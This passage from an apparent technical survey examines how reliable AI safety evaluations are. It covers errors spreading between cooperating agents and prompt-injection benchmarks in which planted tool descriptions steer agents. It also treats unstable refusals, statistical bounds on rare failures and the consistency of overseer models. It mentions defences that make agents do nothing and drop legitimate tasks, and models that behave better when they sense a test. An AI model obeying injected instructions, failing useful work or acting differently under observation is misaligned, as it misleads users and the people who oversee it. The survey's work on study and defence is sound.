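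A single $\beta$ is also too simple for a network with a central agent. In LangGraph, an error that started with the supervisor reached the whole system, but the infection rate was only 9.7% when the error started with a worker. The workers evidently accepted the supervisor's claims much more readily than the supervisor accepted theirs.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. As evidence, they report that corrections in steps 2, 4 and 6 came after 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. But a later correction will almost always come after more contaminated rounds, even if it is just as easy to make. A better test would compare how often early and late corrections succeed.

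### What the criterion misses in a chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. If the agents are numbered in order, all the 1s in $A$ lie just below the diagonal. Every eigenvalue of such a matrix is zero, so its spectral radius is also zero. The criterion then requires $0>\delta$, which is never true, so it predicts that no error will spread.

Chains do pass errors on, however. In the chains that Xie and colleagues tested, the false notice moved forward one agent at a time. They fitted the full equation to these chains, not just the criterion, and estimated $\beta=0.92$ and $\delta=0.005$. Applied to a strictly one-way chain of five agents whose first agent holds the claim, these values give the following results:

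| Round | Expected number of agents holding the claim | Probability that the last agent holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 72% |

The criterion correctly predicts that the claim eventually disappears from the whole chain. No agent can pass the claim back to an earlier one, so once the first agent drops it, nothing can reintroduce it there. But at $\delta=0.005$, the first agent keeps the claim for 200 rounds on average, and a chain of five finishes its work in four or five. The spectral radius measures self-reinforcing growth through loops, and a chain has no loops. The claim spreads to at most one new agent per round, which is still enough for it to reach the end of the chain.

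For a chain, the relevant figure is the probability that the error survives every handoff. If each of the $n$ agents speaks once, this probability is $\beta^{\,n-1}$, or $0.92^4 = 72\%$ here. At $\beta=0.5$ it would be 6%. Agents that can check the evidence themselves, like those Hsu and colleagues studied, should have a lower $\beta$ than agents that only carry out instructions.

### The 17-fold figure

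People often quote *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) as finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure can't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents in the study already failed on 53% of tasks.

The revised version of the study covers 260 configurations, which combine five designs, six benchmarks, and eight or nine models per benchmark from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One design is a single agent. In the "independent" design, several agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The "centralized" design has an orchestrator, the "decentralized" design lets agents debate, and the "hybrid" design combines the two. All five designs had the same tools and a matched computing budget.

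They estimated the 17.2 from token counts in the run records, to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They also defined a simpler measure, the failure rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table gives this ratio, calculated from the published average success rates.

| Design | Factor estimated from tokens | Success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
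|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

By this calculation, independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other designs failed about equally often. It is also unclear what the token-based factor means for independent agents, because they exchange no messages and the same study counts no coordination failures among them. Their rates of contradictions, numerical errors and omissions were also close to a single agent's.

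The factor didn't significantly predict success in the statistical model, either alone ($p=0.658$) or in combination with the number of tools ($p=0.332$). Its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant ($p=0.022$), but not after a correction for the number of effects tested. These results don't prove that spreading errors are harmless, because each design has the same value of the factor on all six benchmarks, which makes the factor's effect hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the designs.

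The type of task made a much larger difference. The table shows the success rates of the four multi-agent designs as relative changes from a single agent's.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Worst multi-agent design | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
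| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news, but crafting an item is not. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent, and the extra messages used up the shared budget. The smaller differences on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified are uncertain because each configuration ran on only 20 tasks.

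### Why two studies rank the same topologies differently

Studies that deliberately introduce faults also differ on which topology is most resilient. Zhou and colleagues ran more than 29,000 tests on 100 tasks, using three models and three topologies. Under message faults, the flat network succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the chain in 3.3% and the hierarchy in 3.2%. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found that hierarchies were most resilient.

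| | Zhou and colleagues: success under faults | *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*: drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3.3% | 23.7% |
| Flat | 53.0% | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | 3.2% | 5.5% |

The two studies use the same names for different designs. In the 2024 study, the agent at the top of the hierarchy received several agents' answers to the same subtask, so it could detect when one was wrong. The supervisor in the 2026 study received evidence from a single worker and had nothing to compare it with. The 2026 "flat" network is really a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision-maker, with an extra direct link from the worker to the decision-maker.

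That link explains nearly all of the flat network's advantage. In the main experiment, five of the six types of fault affected the message in which the worker hands over its evidence, and the direct link carried an undamaged copy of that evidence. When the worker's message was lost, the flat network's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's. When a fault occurred before the worker had finished, the difference was less than one point. With only early faults, the three topologies would have appeared about equally fragile.

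The scoring also made the chain and the hierarchy look worse. For some tasks, a run counted as successful only if both the right answer and the required evidence arrived. One run on a discussion forum produced the correct final answer but counted as a failure because three fields of evidence were missing.

The studies also introduced different faults. The 2024 study made an agent faulty, while Zhou and colleagues damaged only the messages between agents. The direct link gives no protection against a faulty worker, because both copies of the evidence would contain the same mistake. A smaller experiment shows this limit. The flat network succeeded in all 18 runs when the researchers corrupted only the handoff to the verifier, but failed in all 18 when they corrupted the evidence on every path.

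Extra paths also change which failures remain. In the runs with complete records, the flat network failed less often than the chain (32% against 95%), but the share of runs that failed without immediate warning hardly changed (17% against 18%). Over half of the flat network's failures were therefore silent. Most of these came from messages that had lost or changed some of their content but still looked normal to the agent that read them.

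## Checking whether a safety result belongs to the model or to the test

A program that tests an agent has to list the agent's tools in some order and decide how to score a crash, and these choices can change a safety result without anyone noticing. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) measures how much such choices affect test results for *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a tool description.

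### A seed that reorders the tools

Bounite and Iklassov's main test was Agent Security Bench (ASB), with 400 cases made up of 40 attacks in each of ten scenarios. In one case, the agent acts as a psychological counsellor with two legitimate tools. The benchmark adds a third tool, DiagnosisManipulation, whose description contains the attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls it. They ran this case twice with Llama-3.1-8B on a server that gives repeatable output, and the attack failed in one run and succeeded in the other.

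The only difference was Python's *hash seed*, which has nothing to do with how the model picks tokens. The seed affects how Python orders the members of a set, which is an unordered collection. Python draws a new seed each time it starts unless the user fixes one. ASB converts the tool names to a set and then to a list, so the seed determines whether the agent sees the attacker's tool first or last.

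The table shows the effect on seven open models, each run with three to six hash seeds. The last column compares two fixed orders, alphabetical and reverse alphabetical.

| Model | Verdicts that differ between two seeds (average) | Range of attack success rate across seeds | Attack success rate, sorted minus reverse-sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 points | +18.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 | +6.5 |
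| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 | −2.0 |

Between one pair of seeds, 17% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts differed, but its attack success rate moved much less because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Between two seeds, 7% of Gemma-3-27B's verdicts differed, and its attack success rate was 8.2% under both. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server changed nothing for any model.

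The seed affects the verdicts only by changing the order of the tools. In 5,439 of 20,770 comparisons of a case under two seeds, the tool order happened to be the same, and the two verdicts always matched. InjecAgent, a benchmark that lists its tools in a fixed order, gave the same 397 verdicts under different seeds.

Sorting the list to solve this problem introduces a bias, because all of ASB's attacker tools have names that start with a capital letter and its legitimate tools have lower-case names. Computers normally sort capitals first, so the attacker's tool goes to the top of a sorted list and to the bottom of a reverse-sorted one. Against Llama-3.1-8B, 193 attacks succeeded with the sorted list and 118 with the reverse-sorted one. The choice of order also affects comparisons between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart under one order and 12.6 under the other.

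The right rate to report depends on the claim. If attackers can choose where their tool appears, the rate at the worst position matters, which is 48.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. If they can't, the average over random orders is fairer, at 38.1%.

### Broken runs that look safe

ASB scores each attack as either a success or a failure, so a run that crashes counts as a failed attack. In four runs with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, the server rejected every request because the benchmark's message format was incompatible with the models. ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for all four runs, although no attack had reached either model.

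A partial breakdown is harder to spot. One of ASB's defences puts markers around the user's task. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, these markers caused the server to reject 71 of 400 cases, and ASB reported a rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without the defence. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a similar problem in a test of agents that handle financial data. When the program couldn't read an agent's decision, it recorded a default label, such as "quarantine". The logs don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions, so an agent that repeatedly gave unreadable answers could appear stable.

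The remedy is a third verdict, "inconclusive". The test program in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) goes further and aborts a run if it can't find where to insert the attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) also marks a run as inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no warning about it.

An attack can also reach an agent and fail because the agent does nothing, which hardly makes the agent safer. Another ASB defence, which wraps a warning around the task, lowered the attack success rate against Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 percentage points, but in 69% of the attacks it stopped, the agent had made no tool call. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 50.5% to 17.0%. A tester should therefore report how often the agent acts and how much of its ordinary work it finishes.

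The test questions can be at fault. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises a study that found success rates above 80% for attacks involving political activities. The paper argues that the prompts in that category didn't ask for anything harmful, so a model that answered them had not failed.

### The attribution test

Suppose a defence appears to lower the attack success rate. Bounite and Iklassov attribute the drop to the defence only if it is larger than any change the irrelevant settings could have produced. They run system A (with the defence) and system B (without it) under two values of an irrelevant setting, such as two hash seeds. $I_A$ and $I_B$ are the shares of each system's verdicts that change between the two values.

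Each changed verdict moves a system's attack success rate by one case, so A's rate can move by at most $I_A$ and B's by at most $I_B$. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rates under one seed and $\Delta'$ the difference under the other, then

$$|\Delta - \Delta'| \le I_A + I_B$$

The sum on the right is the test's margin. An effect passes if it exceeds the margin under both seeds. No setting that changes as few verdicts could then reverse the effect's direction, even if every change worked against it.

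Take ASB's "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 under another, or 18 and 7 attacks out of 400. Changing the seed altered 59 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it, so the margin is

$$\frac{59 + 44}{400} = 25.8 \text{ points}$$

Both effects are far too small to pass. With only two runs of each system, the seed could explain them, so failing the test doesn't show that the defence is useless.

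A random seed pushes some verdicts up and others down, but some other settings push nearly all the verdicts they change the same way, so a margin as strict as 25.8 points can be reasonable. When Bounite and Iklassov switched Llama-3.1-8B's tool list from reverse-sorted to sorted, 84 of the 93 changed verdicts moved in the attacker's favour. The developer of a defence could also try several seeds and publish the best result, and a calculation that treats the seed as random would not allow for that.

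Five of the 18 combinations of model and defence showed an effect that passed the test. The warning lowered the attack success rate of three models. The markers lowered it for one model and raised it for another, Qwen3-8B, by 18.0 and 20.5 points, where the margin was 8.0. Some real effects probably failed the test. The sandwich defence lowered Qwen3-32B's rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points, about ten times the range across seeds, but this fell short of the margin of 21.0.

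The margin covers only the setting that the tester varied, and comparing just two values of that setting may understate its effect. The number of verdicts that changed across all the seeds tried was 1.5 to 2.3 times the number that differed between an average pair of seeds. Other settings can matter as much. In one comparison, two copies of a server with the same configuration gave different verdicts on 116 of 397 cases.

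### What pinning a seed leaves out

If one laboratory fixed the first seed and another fixed the second, they could measure improvements of 4.5 and 1.8 points from the sandwich defence. Each would get the same result every time, because fixing the seed also fixes the arrangement of the tools.

Plain reruns can also badly understate the effect of wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three commercial models on choosing and calling tools. Harmless rewordings produced a standard deviation 11 to 58 times larger than reruns did.

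For the order of tools, Bounite and Iklassov's solution is to shuffle the tools separately in each case, using a random key that the tester records. Anyone with the key can recreate the order, and the hash seed no longer changed any verdict of the seven models. Some order still has to come first, so two keys gave Llama-3.1-8B different verdicts on 13.6% of cases. But the tester can now average over keys. By the formula given earlier for runs that disagree on a share $d$ of $N$ tasks, the standard deviation of the attack success rate is

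$$\sqrt{\frac{0.136}{2 \times 400}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

for one run and about 0.5 points for an average of eight. The formula assumes that cases vary independently. Separate shuffles satisfy that fairly well, while a single hash seed reorders every case at once and gave about 1.7 times the predicted variance.

Averaging settled the question of the sandwich defence. Bounite and Iklassov wrote down how they would analyse the results, then ran Llama-3.1-8B under eight new keys, with and without the defence. Because both conditions used the same keys, a lucky set of orders couldn't favour either. The defence lowered the attack success rate under all eight keys, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and by 4.8 on average. If the defence made no difference, the chance of all eight results agreeing in direction would be only $2/2^8$, or 0.8% (1.6% after a correction for testing two models).

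The defence does help this model a little on average across randomly drawn orders, even though its effect failed the attribution test. That test guards against an order that someone picked, so a tester who controls the shuffling can rely on the average.

ASB's original paper reports 39 effects of these three defences, each as a single figure, and 32 are no larger than the 5-point change that the hash seed alone produced here. The paper tested different models, so this doesn't show that those effects are false. The seed's influence is hard to measure in commercial models, because even identical reruns changed 13.8% of the verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

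### Refusals that flip

Verdicts also change when a model receives the same harmful request several times. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Across the 20 settings, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. The table shows how often the label changed between seeds at a fixed temperature.

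| Requests whose label changed across five seeds | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Not every change is dangerous. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average across the 20 settings falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable category, and requests about self-harm the most stable. The judge model caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, it gave different labels to identical answers for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 appeared inconsistent.

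The share of unstable requests also depends on the number of runs per request. As Khatchadourian points out, an agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all of three runs, but only a 43% chance in all of eight. Shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies ran each request the same number of times.

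A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label across the 20 settings for 92.5% of requests, and Larsen recommends at least three samples to reach 95%. But the most common label is a poor standard for safety, because a model that complies in three of 20 runs still counts as refusing, even though an attacker can repeat the request until it complies. Among the requests with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two.

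*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 samples. That holds for common failures, but a model that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of showing no failure in 50 samples.

Agents that reason before acting can be even less consistent. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed cases from AgentDojo, another prompt-injection benchmark, up to the point where the agent reads the attack, then ran the rest of each case several times. Without reasoning, two runs gave the same verdict in 90 to 99% of cases for the Qwen3, Llama and Nemotron models. With reasoning, agreement ranged from 65 to 94% across the models tested. The overall attack success rate was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points between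 runs.

Single runs can still be misleading when differences are small. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points on average, but comparing one run with reasoning to one without would show an increase 14% of the time.

### Greedy tests and the case for replay

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with greedy decoding create an illusion of safety. Suppose 1% of a model's sampled answers to a prompt are harmful. Someone who samples 16 answers has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful one, by the earlier formula for errors over many steps. If the greedy answer is harmless, a greedy test records zero risk, however often the tester repeats it. Most users of a chat product get sampled answers and can ask for another.

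The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the hidden risk is in real models, and Joshi and colleagues say their comparison of models is based on simulations. Greedy testing can also overstate risk. If the greedy answer is harmful, the prompt counts as a certain failure even if the model usually refuses. In Larsen's experiment, the share of compliant answers was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, perhaps because some answers became incoherent. Greedy tests may therefore give a fair average and still miss rare failures.

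Auditors still have good reasons to want exact repetition, and Joshi and colleagues accept that it is valuable for debugging and some audits. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, argues for it in medical device assessment, where experts check documents against regulations and keep the records for at least ten years. If a model that prepares these assessments varies from run to run, nobody can tell from one new run whether an assessment changed because the document was revised or by chance.

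Suzuki sent 70 assessment requests to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two days. In 12 of the 14 set-ups, at least one request received different labels on different runs, such as "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied". Claude Opus 5.5, reached through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 requests within a day and cited different passages on 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave the same labels within a day but changed one or two overnight, which a one-day test would have missed. A system that Suzuki's company built reproduced all 776 of its assessments exactly. The company has an interest in this result, and the study did not measure whether the assessments were right.

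Exact repetition isn't always necessary. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an auditor who wants to know why an organisation accepted a result needs a record of the inputs, tool calls and checks behind it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a run from saved model and tool responses without calling the model again. But the record has to be detailed enough. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent quarantined a faulty trade in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one of them. The log kept the names of the tools but not what they returned, so we can't tell from it whether the alert went through.

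On a deterministic server, a tester can sample the model's outputs and still replay a run exactly. With a commercial model, the tester has to rely on the saved records.

### When nothing goes wrong in n runs

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

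$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 20 \approx 2.996$, and statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It has long been used in medicine, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3%. For small $n$, the exact formula is better. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 trials and an upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule of three would give 15%.

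Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. That bound is useful for a type of harm that occurs in 1% of answers, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 2,995 requests. For failures as rare as one in a million, which *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers possible in well-trained models, it would take about 3 million. Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than bounding one model's rate. Kaur estimates that showing one model has half the failure rate of another, 0.5% instead of 1%, takes about 3,700 requests per model.

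All of these figures assume independent runs, but runs of one prompt or template form clusters, like the related tasks discussed earlier. If each group contains $m$ runs with a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table applies this to 100 clean runs. The two middle rows are approximations, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation for a published bound.

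| How the 100 clean runs relate | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All independent | 3.0% |
| 10 prompts with 10 runs each, correlation 0.1 | about 5.5% |
| 10 prompts with 10 runs each, correlation 0.5 | about 15% |
| 10 prompts with 10 runs each, and runs of a prompt always agree | 26% |
| One run replayed exactly 100 times | 95% |

Someone who attacks a model by hand and adapts each attempt to the last has run one trial, however many messages they sent. One such trial can still be strong evidence. In an example by Kaur, a procedure finds the harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of the prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. But to know how often a procedure finds the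 harm, testers have to try it on a model they know is unsafe, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports this.

More runs don't help if the test differs from real use, because the bound covers only prompts like those in the test. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

### From one agent to a group

A bound on one agent's failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate of a group. Suppose five agents work together, and each could still fail up to 3% of the time after 100 clean runs. If they fail independently, the group's failure rate could be 14% when one failure is enough to cause harm, but about 0.03% when harm requires a majority to fail.

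Real agents aren't independent, since they share models and read each other's text. An agent tested alone never sees a harmful instruction that another agent has already accepted and passed on as company policy. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, this kind of framing made false claims very persuasive. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that widely used benchmarks such as HarmBench and AgentHarm test agents in isolation and don't measure how an attack spreads between them.

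The group therefore needs its own test, in which one complete run of the group counts as one trial. A committee of five that talks for 20 rounds produces 100 messages but only one result. The tester should also record whether the attack reached the agent it was meant for. *From Monoliths to Swarms* compares single agents with groups and treats a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness only when most runs exposed the system to the attack. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for several interacting agents, reports the attack success rate alongside pass^k, which measures how often k repeated runs all succeed.

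### What evaluators report

Few published results include enough information for these checks. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading AI companies and found only one measurement reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. None described how strongly the trials were correlated. Most academic papers on agent security report neither repeated runs nor any measure of variation, according to a 2026 review by Pathade, Pawar and Patil, cited by Bounite and Iklassov.

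Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, shows why it matters whether a rate counts prompts or responses. It reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

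Kaur also looked at Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the evaluation programmes of the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In Kaur's assessment, they focus more on whether a model's safety carries over to new kinds of attack than on whether the sample is large enough or resembles real use.

The checklist below draws on Kaur's reporting template and on Bounite and Iklassov's recommendations. The example is the sandwich defence on Llama-3.1-8B, with figures from the two-seed comparison and the later eight-key test.

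| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | Repeating the task lowers the attack success rate on ASB when tools appear in random order |
| What counts as a trial, and how many there were | 400 cases from 10 scenarios, each run under 8 tool orders with and without the defence |
| Model, decoding and server | Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding, vLLM 0.30.0 handling one request at a time |
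| Verdicts that change on a plain rerun | None of 400 |
| Verdicts that change with each irrelevant setting | Hash seed: 59 of 400 without the defence, 44 with it |
| Size of the effect and its spread | 4.8 points lower on average; 3.5 to 6.0 across the 8 orders |
| Whether the testers fixed the analysis in advance | Yes, for the test with 8 orders |
| Inconclusive runs | None in the comparison of two seeds |
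| Inaction and ordinary work | No stopped attack ended without a tool call; legitimate tasks completed rose from 50.5% to 54.8% |
| If there were no failures, the upper bound, adjusted for related runs | Not needed, since some attacks succeeded |
| Number of agents in each run | One, so the result doesn't cover groups |
| Records available to others | Raw results, keys and analysis scripts |

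## Checking whether an overseer gives stable verdicts

Many safety results depend on a model that labels what the agent did. In Larsen's refusal experiment, this judge model sometimes gave identical answers different labels. Overseers do other jobs besides grading finished transcripts. A *gate* allows a proposed tool call, blocks it or refers it to a person. Other overseers check an earlier overseer's verdict or decide which side won a debate. In each job, the verdict can change because the agent behaves differently on a new run, or because the overseer judges the same record differently.

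### Separating the agent's variation from the overseer's

A tester can measure the two separately:

1. Save the transcript of one run and show it to the overseer several times.
2. Run the agent again on the same task, and have the overseer read each new transcript equally often.
3. Compare how much the verdict varies within transcripts and between them.

Let $V$ be 1 if the overseer flags a run as unsafe and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q_i$ be the probability that it flags transcript $i$. The variance of the verdict is then

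$$\text{Var}(V) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(1-q_i)}_{\text{within transcripts, } W} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i-\bar q)^2}_{\text{between transcripts, } B}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent does a task ten times, and the overseer reads each transcript ten times. It never flags six of the transcripts, always flags two, and flags the other two in half of the readings. The average flag rate is 0.3, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Only the two disputed transcripts contribute to $W$, which is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05. The remaining 0.16 is $B$. The overseer's rereading therefore causes about a quarter of the variance, and differences between the agent's runs cause the rest. (With few readings per transcript, this method understates $W$. For $m$ readings, the tester should multiply $W$ by $m/(m-1)$ and take the increase off $B$.)

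The split also helps with planning. Miller's formula for repeated runs of many tasks applies here too, with transcripts in place of tasks and readings in place of runs. With $n$ transcripts and $m$ readings of each, the average flag rate has a variance of $(B + W/m)/n$. In the example, 100 readings spread over ten transcripts give a standard error of about 13 percentage points, while one reading of each of 100 transcripts gives 4.6. New runs usually cost more than new readings, though. The most efficient number of readings per transcript is

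$$m = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\times\frac{\text{cost of a run}}{\text{cost of a reading}}}$$

If a run costs as much as 20 readings, $m$ is 2.5 here, so two or three readings are about right. A tester who reads every transcript only once cannot calculate the split, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per case.

Published results differ on how much of the variation in scores comes from the grader and how much from the model being graded. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), new answers from a model produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as new gradings of the same answers. A panel of three models did the grading, and a single grader would probably vary more. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) rates coding models on an Elo scale, like the one in chess, using a judge that tries out the web pages they build. For Claude Opus 4.7, rerunning the coding model gave a standard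 deviation of 10.4 points, and rescoring the same record gave 8.5. For another model, rescoring varied more than rerunning, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

An overseer also has to read transcripts the same way each time. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams held as chats, in which GPT-5.2 updated a student's grade after every turn. When the same model read the complete transcripts instead, it gave different grades. Turn-by-turn grading had given the top grade too often, apparently because it gave students too much credit for points that detailed follow-up questions had prompted.

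Repeated readings by one overseer can't show how much a verdict depends on which overseer is used. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), constant differences in strictness between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores under the default settings. When one judge compares two systems, its strictness cancels out, but any preference it has for one of them remains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that adding judges reduces that preference, but adding test questions doesn't.

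### Why verdicts flip near a threshold

Many overseers give a score, and ordinary code turns it into a verdict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the code flags every transcript that scores 70 or more, and that repeated scores for one transcript follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. If the transcript's average score is $s$, the code flags it with probability $p = \Phi\big((s-70)/5\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Two verdicts on the transcript then disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$.

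| Average score | Chance that two readings give different verdicts |
|---|---|
| 71 | 49% |
| 75 | 27% |
| 80 | 4% |
| 85 | 0.3% |

The overseer is equally noisy in all four rows. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of models that grade slide decks, therefore recommends looking at the score itself when it is near the threshold.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found the same pattern in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They asked eight of these models which of two answers was better, then added details that shouldn't matter, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. In most of the tests, the details reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone or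 an invented citation in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. A score far from the threshold therefore protects well against noise but much less against bias.

### How often judges agree with themselves

Recent models are fairly consistent when they judge the same input more than once. *AURA-Eval* (2026) had three judges read agent trajectories three times each at temperature 0. The judges gave the same safety verdict all three times in 94.0 to 98.8% of 84 cases, depending on the judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested five ordinary language models from 2026. When shown the same pair of answers again, the models repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts on everyday user requests and 97% or more on questions with a definite answer.

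Other tasks give worse results. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most reliable judge tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that 16 judges run at temperature 0 had an average self-agreement of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on a harder set of questions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

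Some measures of self-agreement depend on the transcripts as much as on the judge. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) tests a safety monitor with the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variance that lies between items, $B/(B+W)$. This correlation is 0.76 in the example with ten transcripts. If nearly all the transcripts were clearly safe, $B$ would be close to zero, and the correlation could be low even for an overseer that hardly ever changed its verdict. A similar effect probably explains why two passes of the same judge in *SkillLearnBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of only 0.61 on safety, although their average scores differed by just 0.10. Many of the safety scores were at the maximum, so there were few differences to rank. Testers should therefore also report the share of verdicts that changed.

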